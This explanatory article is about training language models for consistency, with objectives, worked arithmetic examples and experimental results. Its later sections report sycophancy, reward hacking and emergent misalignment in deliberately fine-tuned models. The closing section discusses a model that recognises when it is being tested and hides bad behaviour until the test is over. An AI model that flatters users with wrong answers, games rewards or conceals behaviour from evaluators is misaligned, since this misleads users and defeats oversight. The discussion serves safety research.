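A developer who can detect differences between a model's direct and decomposed answers could also train the model until the two match. Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on which answers change. In the earlier example, direct answers were right 60% of the time and decomposed answers 80%. The model would become equally consistent either way, but both kinds of answer would be right 80% of the time if the direct answers changed to match the decomposed ones, and only 60% if the decomposed answers changed instead.

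### Scoring answers together

Pres and colleagues trace many contradictions to the way ordinary training scores each answer independently of the model's answers to other prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and a reward function grades it.

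They propose scoring related prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ together with a consistency function, $\phi$, such as the earlier score of −1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. Training should raise the average score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_n \sim p_\theta}\left[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities it gives to possible answers. With scores of 0 and −1, this average is minus the rate of contradictions.

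An ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, such as giving correct answers a high probability, can be combined with $\phi$ in three ways. The strictest is to impose a hard constraint, maximizing $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ only among models whose average $\phi$ is 0. Standard training methods can't easily enforce this, so in practice a developer would sample answers and discard any set that contains a contradiction.

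A softer version adds a penalty and maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the cost of a contradiction. Reinforcement learning can do this by using $\phi$ as a reward.

The last version is a projection. It finds the consistent distribution *q* that is closest to the model's current one, then pulls the model towards it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

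Here *Q* is the set of consistent distributions and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (The published formula adds this term, but the text describes making it smaller, which requires a minus sign.) The usual method is to let the model answer, keep the sets of answers that agree, and fine-tune the model on them.

Compositional consistency fits this framework. For (2×3)+4, let $y_1$ be the answer to 2×3, $y_2$ the direct answer, and $y_3$ the answer to the question with $y_1$ put in. Then

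$$\phi_{\text{comp}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y_2 \sim y_3, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the operadic version, the third prompt contains the first answer, so a training program has to generate that answer before it can write the third prompt. Training on Chen and colleagues' own measure would require an answer key for every step.

For hypothetical consistency, $\phi$ is 0 if the model predicts its own answer correctly, and −1 otherwise. If a model predicts that it will name *Turning Red* but then names *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, training can correct the prediction or change the choice of film. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning of this kind for models' statements about their own behaviour. If a model's stated rule implies that it will refuse a request, but it complies, training may either relax the rule or make the model refuse.

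### Consistent but wrong

A model that answers 0 to everything gets the best possible score on $\phi_{\text{comp}}$, so Pres and colleagues keep $\mathcal{L}$ in all three versions.

Even then, the penalty weight $\lambda$ must not be too large. Suppose $\mathcal{L}$ is the share of direct answers that are right. A model that is right 60% of the time and contradicts itself on 47% of questions scores $0.6 - 0.47\lambda$. A model that always gives the same answer is almost never right and never contradicts itself, so it scores about 0. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1.28, the second model scores higher than the first.

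Rewarding consistency alone can also strengthen a specific mistake. Suppose a model always adds 4 correctly, but answers 2×3 with 7 60% of the time and with 6 40% of the time. Asked for (2×3)+4 directly, it answers 11 70% of the time and 10 30% of the time. A sub-answer of 7 gives a decomposed answer of 11, which matches the direct answer 70% of the time, while a sub-answer of 6 gives 10, which matches only 30% of the time. Training therefore makes 7 more likely. It also makes 11 more likely as the direct answer, because the decomposed answer is 11 more often than 10. The two changes reinforce each other until the model always answers 7 and 11. Agreement rises from 54% to 100%, while accuracy on the whole question falls from 30% to zero.

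Suppose the model also receives a reward of 1 for a correct direct answer, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. Even if the model nearly always answers 7 to the first step, a direct answer of 10 receives about 0.5, while 11 receives about 0, so training moves the direct answer towards 10. Once 10 is the more common direct answer, the reward for agreement is higher for 6 than for 7, and the sub-answer improves too, provided the model still sometimes answers 6. An answer key for whole questions can therefore help correct unmarked intermediate steps.

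### Rewarding agreement among samples

Majority answers can replace an answer key if they are usually right. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3 8B on maths problems without giving it any correct answers. The model wrote eight chains of thought for each problem, and training made it prefer a chain with the most common final answer to one with the least common. Pairs of chains counted for more when the gap in votes between their answers was larger. For example, if one answer got six votes and the other got one, the pair had a weight of (6 − 1)/8, or 0.625. In the first round, the researchers dropped problems on which no answer got at least half the votes.

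After two rounds of training, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Similar training with the correct answers raised it to 64.3% and 20.3%, so having those answers helped very little. Training without them probably worked because the share of votes was strongly correlated with accuracy (0.8).

Harder problems gave the method less training data. Only about a quarter of the MATH training problems produced a clear majority. Requiring 70% of the votes instead of 10% made the preferred answers much better than the rejected ones, but cut the training set from 6,700 pairs to fewer than 700. Requiring half of the votes gave the best results.

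The models became more consistent with each round, which left less for majority voting to improve. On GSM8K, voting among eight chains scored 71.5% after the first round and 71.1% after the second, although single answers kept improving.

### Facts that a model knows but gets wrong

A model can also contradict itself by getting a fact wrong in its chain of thought but right in a separate prompt. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two small Qwen3 models. On a sample of 2,500 problems, a much larger model located the mistake in each wrong solution and, if the mistake was factual, rewrote the fact as a standalone question. In nearly 70% of these cases, the small model answered the question correctly.

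Some of these errors may have been random. A model that gets a fact right nine times out of ten will usually get it right on a second try, whatever the context. But context also seems to matter. When Hu and colleagues added irrelevant conditions to GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%.

To reduce such errors, Hu and colleagues changed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several chains for each problem and training favours those whose reward is above the group's average. GRPO gives every step in a chain the same credit, but Hu and colleagues gave more to steps that agreed with the other chains. The model itself judged whether each other chain supported the step (+1), contradicted it (−1) or did neither (0). Judgements based on chains with correct final answers counted four times as much as the rest.

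The adjustment was small. A step whose agreement was one standard deviation above its chain's average got 5% more credit if the chain succeeded and 5% less blame if it failed. Without limits on the size of the adjustment, training collapsed, and the model did worse on several maths tests than it had before training.

Across three small models and seven benchmarks, the method scored an average of 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than GRPO and 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than the best competing method. About half of that 1.8-point lead came from a two-problem difference on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The share of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's solutions with errors on known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. But the baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so ordinary training on correct answers may account for part of the improvement.

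### Training the whole on the steps

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these training experiments to training for agreement between the steps and the whole. A model answers the steps of a problem, a fixed rule or another model call combines the results, and the combined answer becomes the training target for the model's direct answer. The improved model then produces targets for harder problems. This isn't a general reward for agreement, because training only moves the direct answer towards the combined one.

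Accuracy rose, but how far depended on how accurate the model already was on single steps. In one task, small models trained from scratch had to find routes through a row of connected rooms. Training began with one room, and each of twelve rounds added another. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9% ended with only 19.4%. The lower result is roughly what one would expect if errors compounded, since joining separate one-room routes, each right 79.9% of the time, would produce a correct full route in about 25% of cases on average.

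Correct sub-answers didn't help when the rule for combining them was wrong. In an addition task, the rule split long numbers into blocks, added the blocks separately and wrote the sums side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, which becomes 33 and 77, or 3377. But 1160 + 2245 becomes 33 and 105, or 33105, when the right answer is 3405. A model trained on all the answers this rule produced improved at first and then got worse. Filtering out sums that carried a digit between blocks restored the improvement, and the model could still solve sums with such carries in the test.

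Shin and colleagues found similar benefits with short computer programs and two-step questions, such as "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model first names George III, then gives the year he died, 1820, and that answer becomes the training target for the whole question. These targets were more accurate than the model's direct answers, and training on them worked better.

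Models may need to practise combining steps as well as the steps themselves. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models for correct answers to data-structure problems. Training on separate skills didn't teach models to combine them, whereas training on combined tasks gave them practice at both the skills and combining them.

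### Making bad behaviour more consistent

If a model reliably misbehaves, rewarding consistency may make the problem worse. Africa and Mani tested this in 602 runs with seven consistency methods in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in particular ways, then applied one of the methods and measured the change.

To produce sycophancy, researchers trained models on conversations in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model agrees. The models then also agreed with wrong answers, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task, in 63% of runs, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad advice leads to broader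 harmful behaviour, in 72%.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is harder to remove than reward hacking because it is more stable. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. But selecting for consistency may not have caused the drop in reward hacking. Training models on their own answers without that selection reduced it in 70% of runs and didn't increase sycophancy.

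One of Africa and Mani's methods trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the user suggests one. Earlier studies found that this reduced sycophancy, but in Africa and Mani's experiments sycophancy increased. This is probably because the earlier studies began with ordinary models, whose answers without a suggestion were mostly sound. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even without a suggestion, so training reproduced that sycophancy. The increase was also close to zero in versions of Llama that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports better results from training models to ignore users' wrong suggestions on multiple-choice questions.

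### Objections to the framework

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, and they don't think models should be perfectly consistent.

One objection is that the framework only moves the difficulty, because someone must still choose $\phi$ and collect related prompts. The reply is that recognizing a contradiction is easier than writing a good answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. This is persuasive for comparing two running times, but less so for checking that a question has been split correctly. The addition rule that turned 1160 + 2245 into 33105 would pass an automatic comparison if the model had learned the same mistake.

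Consistency training may also make models too rigid for tasks where the right answer depends on context. Pres and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows when this harm outweighs the benefit, but they argue that in high-stakes settings, a model that can reliably explain its behaviour may be worth some loss of accuracy. Another worry is that larger general-purpose models have often overtaken models with useful structure built in by hand. They reply that $\phi$ constrains a model's answers, not its architecture, so it doesn't hinder scaling.

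The remaining objections concern safety. If people judge which explanations are consistent, they may reward those that merely sound plausible, so Pres and colleagues advise using human feedback sparingly. Strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might also lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. That could help it recognize when someone is testing it and hide bad behaviour until the test is over.

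They answer that developers should keep testing for deception, and that a model trained to describe itself accurately would be easier to oversee and might even report its own deceptive intentions. That depends on the training covering situations in which the model would deceive. If the model behaves well in every training example and describes itself as honest, it gets a perfect score on $\phi$, regardless of what it would do in other situations.
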